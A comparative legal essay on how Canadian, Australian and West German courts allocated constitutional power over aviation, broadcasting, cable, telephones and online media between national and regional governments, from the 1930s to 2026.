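All seven judges in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Johannesson v. Rural Municipality of West St Paul* (1951), which lawyers usually cite by its 1952 report, struck down the statute and the by-law. Most of them found a new basis for federal power over aviation in Viscount Simon's 1946 judgment upholding a national temperance law. Simon wrote that Parliament may legislate on a subject that "goes beyond local or provincial concern or interests" and by its nature concerns the whole country, and he gave aircraft and radio as examples. The judges combined this test with Sankey's remark about the body politic, which Atkin had dismissed, and that remark became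 the main authority for national control of flying. Justice Locke acknowledged that both statements had perhaps been unnecessary when Sankey and Simon made them, but he adopted them because he thought they were right.

Manitoba argued that the by-law was ordinary zoning and that Parliament had never chosen sites for airfields, so the province could act in the meantime. Justice Estey replied that every flight begins and ends on the ground, and that this statute, unlike a general zoning law, singled out aerodromes. Justice Locke said it would be intolerable if a council that disliked engine noise could stop an air mail service to the north. Justice Kellock went furthest, writing that once a subject is of national concern, the provinces lose all power over it, whether or not Parliament has made any law.

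Under Kellock's rule, the provinces lose much of their power over any subject that counts as a national concern. The modern test for national concern, which came out of later cases, is much stricter. The Court could have decided the case on narrower grounds, because the national air regulations already required a licence for every airport, and several judges thought the by-law conflicted with the Aeronautics Act in any case.

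Rinfret, by then Chief Justice, had sided with the provinces in both earlier references, but he now wrote that the whole field of air transport belonged to Parliament. He gave the Privy Council's ruling as his reason and did not revisit his earlier, unsuccessful argument.

Another dispute arose after two landowners near Shawinigan, Quebec, cleared part of a wooded lot in 1998 and built a grass runway in an area reserved for farming, according to AHBL's *Federal Aeronautics Powers Reaffirmed*, a law firm's note. The provincial farmland commission ordered the runway closed. Quebec's law, unlike Manitoba's, protected farmland in general, and in 2010 the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that it was valid. But according to the law firm WeirFoulds, the majority held that the law could not apply to aerodromes, because deciding where they go is at the core of the national power. The landowners won,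 as Johannesson had, but Quebec could still apply its law to other uses of the land.

### Cable television

Cable television made it harder to treat broadcasting as one system. A cable operator sets up a tall aerial, picks up stations that nearby households cannot receive well, and sends the pictures to subscribers along a wire that may lie entirely within one valley.

The Supreme Court of Canada decided two cable cases on 30 November 1977. In one, *Capital Cities Communications Inc. et al. v. Canadian Radio-Television Commission et al*, American broadcasters objected when a Canadian cable company removed the commercials from their Buffalo signals with the national regulator's permission. The Court held that Parliament alone could regulate cable systems and their programming, at least where the systems pick up television signals and pass them on.

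The provinces had stronger facts in the companion case, *Public Service Board et al. v. Dionne et al* (1977). Quebec's Public Service Board had authorised François Dionne and Raymond d'Auteuil to run cable systems in separate districts of eastern Quebec, including Matane and Rimouski, and Dionne challenged the Board's authority. Both businesses and all their customers were local. Quebec, supported by four other provinces, argued that broadcasting a programme and distributing it by cable were two enterprises under different owners. The Supreme Court of Canada held, by six votes to three, that the province had no power to regulate the cable systems.

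Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon, dissenting with Justices Beetz and de Grandpré, accepted that Parliament controlled radio, including the aerial, but would have left the rest of the system to Quebec. He argued that the 1867 Act puts telegraph lines under the provinces unless they cross a border, and that a coaxial cable is an improved telegraph line. Both carry electrical signals along a wire, as the telephone does. Morse's telegraph used pulses of direct current, the telephone used a current shaped by the voice at frequencies under 10 kilohertz, and coaxial cable works at around 100 megahertz. A provincial telephone company owned most of the wires in Dionne's district and leased him space on them. Pigeon thought that national power over radio existed because nobody can keep radio waves inside a province, and that this reason did not apply to a signal in a cable.

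He also asked how far the majority's reasoning would extend, since taxi firms, police forces and power companies all use radio, and some hotels feed more television sets from one aerial than a small cable company does. He compared a cable company to a ferry running within one province, which must obey national rules of navigation but is otherwise a provincial business. He wrote that divided control might be troublesome, but that "Divided jurisdiction is inherent in any federal system." Quebec's Board, for its part, wanted cable companies close to their communities so that local people could be heard.

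Chief Justice Bora Laskin, for the majority, said that the question turned on what the service consists of, not on who owns it or where its customers live. The cable companies received broadcasts and delivered them to viewers, which made them "a link in a chain" running from the station to the set at home. He thought the cable could no more be separated from the signals for constitutional purposes than railway tracks could be separated from the trains' service. Divided control would invite confusion and offend the principle that each level of government's powers are exclusive. It did not matter whether the operators cut or changed programmes, or what share they might one day make themselves. Laskin left open the case of a cable company that carried only its own local programmes.

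Pigeon's test implies an answer on taxis and hotels, though he did not spell it out. A taxi firm uses radio to provide rides, while Dionne's customers paid for television. Pigeon was weaker on the precedent. He based national power on the opinions of Anglin, Newcombe and Smith, but Dunedin had also relied on defining an undertaking as an arrangement, which does not depend on how the signal travels. Pigeon had a good answer to the concern about confusion, which was that national control of the aerial and provincial control of prices and franchises could have worked side by side, with some friction, as they did for many other users of radio. The Court has left the provinces some limited room. In 1978 it let Quebec enforce a ban on cartoons in children's advertising against Kellogg's, although the advertisements ran on television, because the ban applied to the advertiser and did not regulate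 the station.

### Provincial telephone companies and antenna sites

In his dissent, Pigeon had assumed that most telephone companies other than Bell were provincial, and most people at the time would have agreed. The Prairie governments owned the telephone companies in their provinces. Alberta Government Telephones had lines only within Alberta and was overseen by the province's regulator. In the 1980s CNCP Telecommunications, a competitor in long-distance service, asked the national regulator to order a connection to its network, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court of Canada.

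In 1989 Chief Justice Brian Dickson held that the Alberta company was an interprovincial undertaking. As in *Dionne*, he asked what service it provided rather than where its wires ended. Its subscribers could call the rest of Canada and the world because the company had joined the other large telephone companies in an organisation that planned and ran the national network. A connection at the border alone would not have been enough. The company still won the case, because the Railway Act, which then governed telephones, did not bind a provincial government's own agencies. Parliament made the Telecommunications Act of 1993 binding on those agencies, and the next year the Court applied the 1989 reasoning to a small independent company in Quebec.

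The Alberta decision goes further beyond Bell than it first appears. In Bell, decided in 1905, Parliament had authorised one company to cross provincial borders, and the judges refused to treat its local calls separately. Alberta's company had no such charter and never left the province, so the court relied on its agreements with other companies to find an interprovincial connection. On this view, almost no telephone company could be purely local once people expected to be able to call anyone. Lower courts later used the same national power over telecommunications to stop Quebec from making internet providers block gambling websites.

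Mobile phones also led to a dispute much like Johannesson's. Rogers, a mobile phone company, wanted to put up an antenna in Châteauguay, near Montreal. According to Law Times' *Notice of reserve pursuant to Cities and Towns Act (Que.)*, a digest of the case, the national minister of industry approved the site. The city said it feared for the health and well-being of people nearby, and served a notice that barred all construction on the land for two years. A few days before the notice ran out, the city renewed it for another two years.

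In 2016 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Rogers. Eight of the nine judges held that the notice was invalid from the start because its main purpose and effect was to choose the antenna's location, which only the national government may do. They declined to apply the double aspect doctrine and said that the ideal of cooperation between governments could not validate a measure outside the city's powers. Justice Clément Gascon also ruled for Rogers, but on the narrower ground used in the Shawinigan case. He accepted that a city could act to protect its residents' health and plan the use of its land, and held only that this notice could not apply to Rogers because it impaired the core of the national power over radiocommunication.

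## Radio, aircraft and television in Australia

In September 1934, within a few days of each other, Dulcie Williams kept a radio set without a licence in Sydney and Henry Goya Henry flew an aeroplane there while suspended as a pilot. Both argued in the High Court of Australia that the national Parliament had no power to make the rules they had broken. Williams lost and Henry won, although five of the six judges in her case also sat in his. Australia's 1901 Constitution does not mention radio or aircraft. It lists the subjects on which Parliament can legislate, which include "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, and other like services" but not transport in general, and it leaves subjects not on the list to the states.

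### A radio set in Surry Hills

Officers of the Postmaster-General's Department called on Williams on 26 September 1934. They found a five-valve set with an indoor aerial and heard speech broadcast by a Sydney station, 2KY. The next day she admitted that she owned the set and had no listener's licence. The Wireless Telegraphy Act of 1905 made it an offence to keep, without authority, an appliance for receiving "messages by means of wireless telegraphy", and a magistrate fined her £1. *Is Aunty Even Constitutional?* (Lillingston, 2014), which attacks the High Court's decision, describes her as a ship stoker's wife who lived in a single boarding-house room.

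Government lawyers had known of the problem for years. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Opinion No. 1453* answered a 1929 memorandum from the Postmaster-General's Department, which was worried because unlicensed listeners had begun to dispute the Act in the police courts. A Melbourne magistrate had fined one of them £2 but suspended the case for a month in case the High Court struck the Act down. The opinion declared the Act valid, relying on a 1908 remark by Samuel Griffith, then Chief Justice, who had written that he could not doubt the powers over posts and telegraphs extended to wireless telegraphy and to later discoveries "of a like kind".

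Griffith's remark was weak support. He made it in passing, in a case about trade-union labels, and in 1908 wireless mostly meant Morse code sent from one station to another. He had said that a telegraph could work without wires, but he had not considered one that sent messages to everybody at once.

Williams's barrister, Albert Piddington, built his case on that difference. He argued that anyone could use the post, the telegraph or the telephone to reach anyone else, get an answer and expect the exchange to stay private, while a radio listener could do none of these things. He also used the Privy Council's 1932 ruling on Canadian radio against the government. Viscount Dunedin had held in that case that an undertaking was an arrangement. Piddington argued that broadcasting was a wholly different arrangement from wireless telegraphy, so their use of the same equipment proved nothing.

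E. M. Mitchell, for the government, argued three alternative grounds for upholding the Act: broadcasting was a telephonic service, or else a "like" service, or else part of trade between the states, since radio waves cross borders and stations interfere with one another. The Court heard the case in March 1935 and again in October, and ruled against Williams five to one on 17 December.

### Function, means and conversation

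Chief Justice John Latham began with the 1905 Act, which required a "message". He pointed out that the first telegraphs were semaphores, and that people had always called their signals messages even though anybody in sight could read them. A coded telegram is also a message, even if the clerk who sends it cannot understand it. For Latham, the essence of a message was that one person sends it, at a distance, to one or more others, so even a musical programme counted. This definition requires a human sender, though that requirement did not affect the case. Latham was also defining a word in the Act that section 51(v) of the Constitution does not use.

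He gave two answers to the constitutional question. The first was that broadcasting is telephonic, because a telephone reproduces sound at a distance and is still a telephone if somebody attaches a loudspeaker so that the whole room can hear.

In case he was wrong about that, Latham also held that broadcasting was a "like" service because it had the same function as the others. Post, telegraph and telephone use different equipment, but they are, "each of them, communication services". So is broadcasting, and so would be any form of communication discovered later. He rejected equipment as the test because power lines also use electricity, and because the post office uses horses, ships and aeroplanes without giving Parliament a general power over horses. Privacy and public access didn't matter either, since a postal service would still be a postal service if an autocrat reserved it for his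 friends or had a censor copy every letter.

Justice Hayden Starke voted with Latham but adopted the test that Latham had rejected. He wrote that likeness depends "upon the likeness of the means by which the service is performed". The telegraph and the telephone both work by electricity along a wire, and radio works without the wire. Starke did not explain how the post, the first service on the list, fits this description.

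Justices George Rich and Herbert Evatt, writing together, conceded that radio does not let one man communicate with another "when he wishes", but thought that a power intended for unforeseen developments should be read broadly. They too called broadcasting a telephonic service. Justice Edward McTiernan thought he was bound by the Canadian ruling. All five relied on it, although Canada's list of powers refers to "telegraphs" and "undertakings" and Australia's refers to "services".

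Justice Owen Dixon dissented. He would have acquitted Williams under the 1905 Act because he took a message to be something sent to definite people, and a broadcast to be a form of public performance. On the Constitution, he read the list by function, as Latham did, but described the function more exactly. In his view, the three named services each give people at a distance an organised means "to communicate one with another", and their most important feature, which broadcasting lacks, is that an individual can start the exchange.

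Dixon was as willing as Latham to include new inventions. He wrote that "other like services" would cover every system of communication between individuals, including those "undiscovered and unthought of" in 1901, and he did not think the government had to run them. He and Latham disagreed about how generally to describe the old services. Radio is a "like" service if the old ones exist to carry communications over a distance, but not if they exist to let individuals exchange communications. Reading by function does not settle which description is right, and neither does the word "like".

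Lillingston points out that Latham's broader description would also cover newspapers, which communicate with many people at a distance, so a power over all "communication services" would let Parliament control the press under a clause about the post. He imagines Latham's wife sending him out for "carrots, celery, spinach, or other like items" and Latham bringing back fried chicken, on the ground that it is all food. This is a good objection to Latham's broader description, but it does less damage to the view of Rich and Evatt, who said that "telegraphic" and "telephonic" had come by usage to refer to electrical transmission. Mitchell had suggested something close to limiting the power to communication services that work by electricity. That limit would exclude newspapers and power lines, but it would also exclude the post.

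The constitutional scholar Geoffrey Sawer, whom Lillingston quotes, wrote in 1967 that Dixon's reading was "overwhelmingly more probable" as an account of what the founders intended. That historical claim is hard to dispute, since the services of 1901 existed mainly for private exchange. The five majority judges in *Brislan* disagreed about which word covered broadcasting, but all of them held that section 51(v) covered it, so Lillingston goes too far in calling the case a weak precedent because no four of them shared a reason. He is more convincing when he notes that Latham had been attorney-general in the government that set up the national broadcaster in 1932, and that *Brislan* was his first case on the Court. The costs came to £164 12s 11d, more than 160 times the fine, and bankrupted Williams about two years later.

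### Television

Dixon had remarked in 1935 that the radio audience, "without television", could not see the speaker. People were watching television daily by the time the Court considered it in *Jones v Commonwealth (No 2)* (1965). In that case, a landowner challenged the national government's compulsory purchase of land for the Australian Broadcasting Commission. The Court applied *Brislan* and treated television as another form of broadcasting. According to Lillingston, Justice Victor Windeyer said in *Jones* that Dixon had been right in *Brislan*, but the Court did not reopen the question.

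In 1966 the judges also upheld national limits on who could control television stations. The power that had first covered post and telegrams now extended to television programmes and the ownership of stations. Justice Frank Kitto reasoned that Parliament could ban television broadcasting altogether, and so could lift the ban on whatever terms it chose, including terms about ownership. Latham had made a similar argument in *Brislan*, writing that a Parliament that disapproved of telephones could abolish them.

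### A pilot under suspension

Henry's licence was suspended for fourteen days from 28 September 1934. Two days later he made several short flights near Mascot Aerodrome in Sydney, all within New South Wales. A magistrate convicted him under national air navigation regulations that applied to every flight in the country.

Officials had assumed that the national government could make such rules. One wrote in a request for legal advice, printed in the Australian Government Solicitor's *Opinion Number. 1506*, that the lawyers were "of course aware" that the government controlled civil aviation. Ministers had been less sure in 1920. Section 51(xxxvii) of the Constitution allows states to hand subjects over to the national Parliament, and that year the state premiers agreed to hand over aviation, with some reservations. Four states passed Acts to do so, but only Tasmania's came into force, and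 New South Wales passed none. The national Parliament still passed the Air Navigation Act of 1920, which authorised regulations to carry out the Paris convention on flying, the treaty that had decided Canada's aircraft case, and for "the control of air navigation in the Commonwealth".

In *The King against Burgess; Ex parte Henry* (1936), the High Court of Australia held that Parliament had no general power over aviation. The Constitution's list of Parliament's powers did not include the word "transport". Latham wrote that if it had, the word would certainly have covered aircraft, even though nobody was flying aeroplanes in 1900.

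The closest listed power was over trade and commerce with other countries and among the states, which plainly covered a flight from Sydney to Melbourne. The government argued that it also covered Henry's flights, because local and interstate pilots use the same air and the same aerodromes. If one pilot lands clockwise under state rules and another anticlockwise under national ones, they may collide. Latham accepted the danger but said that "wisdom or expediency" could not control the natural meaning of the words. Chief Justice Anglin had given convenience more weight in Canada's radio case, and the American Supreme Court had allowed Congress to impose safety rules on local trains that shared a railway with interstate ones. Latham noted that his own Court had always refused to follow the American cases. Dixon wrote that judges must keep the line between interstate and local commerce "however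 artificial it may appear", and Evatt and McTiernan called the claim to general control a "mere usurpation" of the states' powers.

Latham said the Court would face a new problem if the government ever proved that it could not regulate interstate flying without directly regulating local flying. The government had produced no evidence of this in Henry's case.

This time New South Wales sent a barrister to argue against the national government, whereas Dixon had noted in *Brislan* that nobody had raised the broadcasting question on the states' behalf. The Hokitika Guardian's *Civil Aviation* (1936), a New Zealand press report of the ruling, quoted the Controller of Civil Aviation as predicting chaos and reported that ministers feared for their control of broadcasting. That fear was unfounded, because *Brislan* was less than a year old and rested on constitutional wording that had no counterpart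 for aircraft.

### Control by treaty

The judges reached a different conclusion on the part of the Act that authorised regulations to carry out the Paris convention. Section 51(xxix) lets Parliament make laws on "external affairs", and New South Wales argued that this could not include rules about what people did inside Australia. Latham replied by going through the government's list of Australia's treaties, whose subjects included war graves, obscene publications, dangerous drugs and the use of white phosphorus in matches. He thought no one could say in advance that a subject could never properly come under an international agreement.

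Evatt and McTiernan went further and said that Parliament could carry out treaties even on working conditions. Within three months the Privy Council decided the opposite for Canada in the *Labour Conventions* case. Dixon was more cautious than Evatt and McTiernan, and called it "an extreme view" that the government could gain power over a purely internal matter merely by promising another country to regulate it. He saw no such difficulty with flying, because the aeroplane "defies territorial boundaries".

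Henry still won, because a law that depends on a treaty has to carry the treaty out, and four of the five judges found that these regulations did not. Under the convention, for example, each country could register only aircraft that belonged to its own nationals. The Australian regulations accepted aircraft owned by any British subject and, as Dixon read them, by friendly foreigners living in any British territory. Dixon held that Parliament could not take general control of a subject "under colour of carrying out an external obligation". Starke, dissenting, thought the differences were minor. Some were, such as the use of a blue signal flag where the convention specified a white one, and of distances in miles.

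### How the national government regained control of the air

The government first tried to change the Constitution, asking voters in March 1937 to add air navigation and aircraft to the national list. About 54 per cent agreed, but an amendment also needs a majority in at least four of the six states, and only Victoria and Queensland voted in favour. The states then passed uniform laws that applied the national regulations within their borders, according to the encyclopedia entry *R v Burgess; Ex parte Henry*.

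The government also wrote new regulations in 1937 that kept closer to the convention. Henry tested those as well, by flying too low over Mascot. He lost in the High Court of Australia's *The King against Poole and Another; Ex parte Henry [No. 2]* (1939), so national rules now validly covered a flight within one state.

The power over interstate trade also gave Parliament some control over aviation. Kuribayashi, in a thesis on Australian air law, treats it as an important source of control because the Constitution gives Parliament no specific power over aviation. In *Australian National Airways Pty. Ltd. v. The Commonwealth* (1945), the High Court of Australia allowed Parliament to set up a government airline to fly between states, but not to give it a monopoly, because section 92 of the Constitution protects free trade among the states.

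By 1965 the Chicago convention had replaced the Paris one, and national regulations required a licence for commercial flights within a single state. Officials deciding whether to grant a licence could consider only the safety, regularity and efficiency of air navigation. Regulation 200B in effect let the holder of a national licence run its service regardless of state law. New South Wales had its own licensing system, under which it had given East-West Airlines a route to the country town of Dubbo. A competitor, Airlines of New South Wales, asked the High Court to set aside the state's system.

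The Court upheld the national safety licences and struck down regulation 200B. According to MDWiki's *Airlines of New South Wales Pty Ltd v New South Wales*, Chief Justice Garfield Barwick thought that licensing local flights protected interstate and foreign ones, whereas regulation 200B went beyond safety and authorised the local service itself. The state could therefore still decide which airlines flew to Dubbo. Barwick dissented on that result because he thought the state Act conflicted with the national regulations, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Air Licensing Right Upheld*.

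By 1965, then, the federal government had most of the power over air safety that Latham had refused it in 1936. Getting it had taken two treaties, a failed referendum and the states' help, and the government still could not award a local air route over a state's objection. That same year, the Court needed only *Brislan* to uphold federal power over television.

### New plants under an old patents power

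Griffith made his 1908 remark about wireless in a judgment that read another entry on the list narrowly. Section 51(xviii) covers "copyrights, patents of inventions and designs, and trade marks". Parliament had legislated for labels showing that union members had made the goods, and Griffith's majority held that such a label was not a trade mark as people understood the term in 1900. Justice Henry Higgins dissented, arguing that usage in 1900 gave judges "the central type" of a trade mark but not "the circumference of the power".

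The High Court adopted Higgins's approach in *Grain Pool of Western Australia v Commonwealth* (2000). National Acts of 1987 and 1994 gave plant breeders exclusive rights over new varieties, and the Grain Pool, which marketed Western Australia's grain, was in a dispute over rights to a barley called Franklin. It argued that these rights were not patents of inventions, because they did not require the inventiveness that patent law demands. All seven judges upheld the Acts. Because the Constitution's drafters knew that patent law had kept changing through the nineteenth century, the judges expected the meaning of "inventions" to change with technology.

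In *Grain Pool*, the Court still compared the new right with the old kind, so the decision is more demanding than it may look. A plant breeder creates something new through skill and effort, and the law rewards this with an exclusive right for a limited time, as it does for the inventor of a machine. A court could not have applied this reasoning to aircraft in 1936, because the list of federal powers had no general entry for transport, and so no central type to compare them with.

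### Power over companies

Parliament can often avoid these arguments by relying on section 51(xx) of the Constitution, which gives it power over "foreign corporations, and trading or financial corporations formed within the limits of the Commonwealth". Most sizeable businesses are trading corporations, but for most of the twentieth century it was unclear how many of a company's activities the power covered.

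The High Court settled much of this in *New South Wales v Commonwealth* (2006), known as the *Work Choices* case after the employment legislation it concerned. National employment law had rested chiefly on a power to settle industrial disputes extending beyond one state. In 2005 Parliament rewrote it to rest mainly on the corporations power, so that a company was covered simply because it was a company. The states and several unions sued. By five votes to two, the Court held that Parliament may regulate a company's activities and relationships beyond its trading, including its relationships with employees.

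The states pointed out that voters had repeatedly rejected proposals to widen national power over companies and employment. The majority drew no conclusion from these votes, because people vote against referendums for many reasons and a failed proposal does not shrink powers already in the text. Justice Ian Callinan gave the failures great weight in his dissent, and he and Justice Michael Kirby both warned about the consequences for the states. Evatt and McTiernan had already described the majority's method in *Burgess*, writing that judges must first work out what the national powers cover, and only then what remains for the states. Because the constitution lists only the national powers, this method leaves the states little protection once a court reads one of those powers broadly.

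Since *Work Choices*, Parliament can use the corporations power to regulate a television network, an airline or a website operator without any court deciding whether its service is like a telephone. The power depends on who is acting, whatever technology they use. A trading company that flew only between Sydney and Dubbo would come under it. Henry, flying on his own account, probably would not, and Williams in her boarding house certainly would not. Partnerships and many public bodies also fall outside it, so Parliament still needs its other powers to regulate everybody who uses a technology.

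### The social media ban

A national law that took effect in late 2025 bars large social media platforms from letting anyone under 16 hold an account. In November 2026 seven High Court judges heard challenges from Reddit, the online discussion forum, and the Digital Freedom Project, a libertarian group. AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026) reports that the challengers relied on the implied freedom of political communication, a limit on all Australian lawmakers that the Court has inferred from the Constitution's provisions for elected government. The reported argument was about whether the ban burdens political debate too heavily, not whether section 51(v) or the corporations power covers social media.

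The Court had announced no decision by early December, and on the reported arguments it can decide the case without addressing the list of powers. Lawyers have good reason not to contest that point. The platforms' operators are mostly companies, and the services carry electrical communications, so they resemble the telephone more closely than radio did. Even Dixon's narrower test would cover private messages between users, though it is less clear that it would cover a post addressed to the whole world. But a decision that merely assumes the power exists would not set a precedent on that point. Dixon noted in 1935 that the radio regulations had long enjoyed an "immunity from attack", and the aviation regulations also went unchallenged until Henry.

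Reddit's fallback argument raises a different classification question. According to AAP's *Reddit calls on High Court to slip social media ban*, Reddit wants the Court to declare that it is not an "age-restricted social media platform" if the law is valid. Reddit says it lacks features central to social media, such as a reliance on networks of friends. If Reddit wins only on that point, Parliament can rewrite the definition, but a new definition alone may not save the ban if the judges find that it breaches the implied freedom.

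## Television in West Germany

West Germany's government defended its plans for television with a power that looked much like Australia's section 51(v). Article 73(7) of the Basic Law, the constitution of 1949, gave the national parliament exclusive power over the *Post- und Fernmeldewesen*, the postal and telecommunications system. In the *First Television Case* (1961), the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the government. It held that this power covers the sending of television signals, but that programmes and the organisation of the broadcasters that make them belong to the *Länder*, the states. German media law still separates carriage from content, and lawmakers have extended the division to the internet.

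### Adenauer's television company

After the war the Western occupying powers handed German radio to public corporations independent of the government and the post office, and gave them both the studios and the transmitters. By 1960 nine of these corporations jointly ran the country's only television channel. By then engineers could also use two higher frequency bands, which had room for at least one more national channel. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wanted someone other than the corporations to run it.

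The Adenauer government's bill, printed by the Bundestag as *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über den Rundfunk* (1959), proposed a national television body that would contract its programmes out to private companies. The *Länder* governments unanimously rejected the bill in the Bundesrat, the upper chamber, Wolfrum reports, and the opposition called the project *Staatsfunk*, state broadcasting. Parliament eventually passed only the parts that set up two radio stations.

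On 25 July 1960, without any Act of Parliament, Adenauer and his justice minister, Fritz Schäffer, founded Deutschland-Fernsehen-GmbH with a capital of 23,000 marks. Schäffer held 11,000 marks of this as trustee for the *Länder*, none of which had agreed to take part. According to the bpb, Germany's agency for civic education, the government hoped that a share in the company would keep them from suing. No *Land* joined, and a month later Schäffer handed his shares to the national government. The company could have at most fifteen supervisors, and the government could nominate up to ten of them.

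Hamburg and Hesse sued, and Lower Saxony and Bremen joined them. Social Democrats led all four governments. Adenauer, a Christian Democrat, wanted the channel on air before the next national election. The Court issued an interim order stopping the launch two weeks before its planned date of 1 January 1961.

### The argument for national control

The government had a better case than its tactics suggest. It argued that broadcasting had developed under the postal power. From 1926 the national post office had let radio companies use its transmitters only if they met conditions on political neutrality and organisation, so the drafters of the Basic Law had presumably taken over a power that already covered these matters. In the notes to its bill, the government added that *Rundfunk* (broadcasting) had always been a single legal concept, and that hardly any sensible law could deal with only one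 side of it.

The federal government's best argument relied only on its power over broadcasting technology, which nobody disputed. The airwaves had room for only a few stations, so somebody had to decide who got a transmitter. Article 5 of the Basic Law guarantees free reporting by broadcasting and binds every public authority. The government concluded that before assigning a frequency, it had to consider how the applicant was organised and whether its programmes would be balanced. On this view, a station that held one of the few places would have to serve the whole public.

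The government also answered in advance the objection that culture is a matter for the *Länder*. It said that no legislature in a free society may regulate culture as such, and that the national parliament already affected culture through its powers over copyright, film, research funding and the export of artworks. Whoever controls transmitters also decides which serve a region and which serve the whole country, and the government thought only the national parliament could look after national stations.

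### What "telecommunications" covers

The Court read *Fernmeldewesen* in its ordinary sense, as a technical term for sending signals over a distance. National power therefore starts when sound and pictures leave the studio for the transmitter. It covers frequencies, the site and strength of transmitters, and protection from interference, but not studio equipment or programmes, because broadcasting is only a "user" of the telecommunications network. In *Brislan*, Chief Justice Latham had asked whether radio as a whole was like the post and the telephone, whereas the German judges asked which parts of broadcasting consisted of sending signals. Justice Starke had brought radio under national power by focusing on the means of communication, but in West Germany that approach left most of television outside national power.

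Other articles of the Basic Law supported a narrow reading of the federal power over telecommunications. Article 5 mentions broadcasting alongside the press and film, and the national parliament could pass only framework laws on the press and film. The drafters are unlikely to have limited its power over newspapers and cinema but given it complete control of broadcasting through the word "telecommunications", which refers to sending signals. The Canadian and Australian lists of powers contain no comparable clue.

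The Basic Law leaves to the *Länder* every subject it does not assign to the national government, so the Court read the list of national powers strictly and resolved doubts against the national government. It was especially strict about culture, which it treated as a matter for the *Länder* unless a clear rule provided otherwise. The Court accepted that national powers over copyright or political parties could affect parts of a programme, such as the airtime parties receive, but held that even together these powers did not amount to a power over programmes.

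The history was harder for the Court to deal with, because national officials had plainly influenced programmes before 1933. The judges replied that the interior ministry, not the post office, had done this, that the *Länder* had objected at the time, and that the controls came close to censorship. Stations could take political news only from an agency in which the national government held 51 per cent. The drafting records of 1948 and 1949 only partly supported the *Länder*. They show that the drafters gave the technical side to the national parliament and the "cultural side" to the *Länder*, but left open who would control how broadcasting was organised. The Court gave organisation to the *Länder* too, largely because it matters much more for programmes than for transmitters.

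The *Länder* of Hamburg, Lower Saxony and Schleswig-Holstein had given their joint broadcaster monopolies on programmes and transmitters. The Court upheld the programme monopoly but, by the same reasoning, struck down the transmitter monopoly.

### Who deals with scarce frequencies

The judges agreed that only national rules could prevent chaos on the air. But they held that a power extends to a neighbouring subject only if the power cannot be used without regulating that subject, and engineers can plan frequencies without knowing what the stations will broadcast. The post office therefore had to judge applicants on technical grounds alone. The government could not rely on Article 5 either, because it binds whichever legislature has power over programmes but does not assign that power.

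The Court then held that, because scarce frequencies and money allowed only a few broadcasters, legislatures had to guarantee by statute that all important groups in society could influence those broadcasters and that programmes met a minimum standard of balance. This was close to what the government had argued, except that the duty fell on the *Länder*.

The Court's answer on licences is less complete. If two broadcasters want the last free frequency, engineering criteria can't settle which should get it. The Court required national officials, when assigning frequencies, to take account of the *Länder*'s rules on who may broadcast. For a national channel, this works only if the *Länder* agree among themselves. The government argued that the need for agreement justified national power, as did the cost of television, which no single regional broadcaster could bear. The Court disagreed, because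 *Länder* that choose to cooperate keep their power, whereas a national law can override them. In 1977, Canada's Supreme Court refused a similar split for cable television because it feared that divided control would cause confusion.

### The duty of loyalty

Adenauer's company would have been unconstitutional even if the national government had won the argument over telecommunications. The Court relied on *Bundestreue*, an unwritten duty of loyalty that the national government and the *Länder* owe each other. It had already used this duty to make richer *Länder* help poorer ones, and now applied it to how governments negotiate.

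The *Länder* had appointed a commission of two Christian Democrats and two Social Democrats to negotiate about broadcasting, but the national government never invited it to talks. Instead, Adenauer's ministers worked out the plan for the company in July 1960 with Christian Democrat and allied politicians. The heads of all the *Länder* governments met on 22 July and made counter-proposals. Adenauer's reply reached them on 25 July, after he had signed the agreement founding the company. The Court held that the national government may not divide the *Länder* by party, reach an agreement with its allies and then present the others with the result.

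The court also found a breach of Article 5, because the state owned the whole company and could change the neutrality promises in its charter at any time. The company never went on air. A radio feature by Wilmes includes a recording of Adenauer telling parliament that his cabinet agreed the judgment was wrong.

The national government's duty of loyalty to the states also limits the power it kept. The government may not use its control of frequencies to take frequencies or transmitters away from existing broadcasters. Otherwise, it could have silenced a station by technical means even though it could not write programme rules.

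### Treaties among the *Länder*

The *Länder* signed a treaty in June 1961 to found their own second channel, ZDF, which began broadcasting on 1 April 1963. Such treaties became the normal way to make nationwide media law without the national parliament. The heads of the *Länder* governments negotiate the treaty, and each regional parliament then enacts it as its own law. In its 1994 *Cable penny* decision, the Federal Constitutional Court approved this method for setting the fee that pays for public broadcasting.

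Setting the broadcasting fee by treaty gives every *Land* a veto. In December 2020 Saxony-Anhalt's government withdrew a treaty raising the monthly fee by 86 cents before its parliament could vote on it, which blocked the increase in all sixteen *Länder*. The next year the Federal Constitutional Court put the increase into effect provisionally, because the *Länder* share a duty to fund the broadcasters properly.

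Regional control did not keep politicians out either. Dörr explains in *The Federal Constitutional Court's ZDF Ruling and Its Consequences* that the judges found the *Länder*'s rules for ZDF largely incompatible with broadcasting freedom in 2014. Too many members of its supervisory bodies came from government and politics, the same fault the Court had found in Adenauer's company.

Regulation of content also continued after the shortage of frequencies ended. The Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Third Broadcasting Case* (1981) that private broadcasting needs statutory safeguards even if frequencies are no longer scarce. In its *Fifth Broadcasting Case* (1987), it extended constitutional protection to services similar to broadcasting. The *Länder* agreed a general broadcasting treaty that year and amended it repeatedly. The amended version, the *Interstate Broadcasting Treaty* (2017),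 covered product placement, private channels and a new service for young people from the public broadcasters.

The State Media Treaty replaced the Interstate Broadcasting Treaty in November 2020. It covers broadcasting, online media, the menus on smart televisions, and "media intermediaries", meaning services such as search engines and social networks that select and present other people's content. Large intermediaries must disclose the main criteria they use to select and rank content, and may not systematically disadvantage journalism without good reason.

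National laws made under two powers exist alongside the treaty. The telecommunications power supports the rules on networks and frequencies. The concurrent power over economic matters in Article 74 supports rules on online businesses, such as their liability for what users post. Much of the law on online businesses has since moved into EU law.

### A video platform

The line drawn in 1961 still largely works for YouTube. National telecommunications law governs the internet connection that carries a video to a phone in Munich. A channel that streams live editorial content on a schedule can count as broadcasting under the *Länder*'s treaty. If it does, it needs a licence unless its audience is small or it matters little to public opinion. The line is fairly clear here, though the results can seem odd. In 2017 regional regulators told PietSmiet, a group of video-game players, that its round-the-clock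 stream on Twitch, a similar platform, needed a broadcasting licence.

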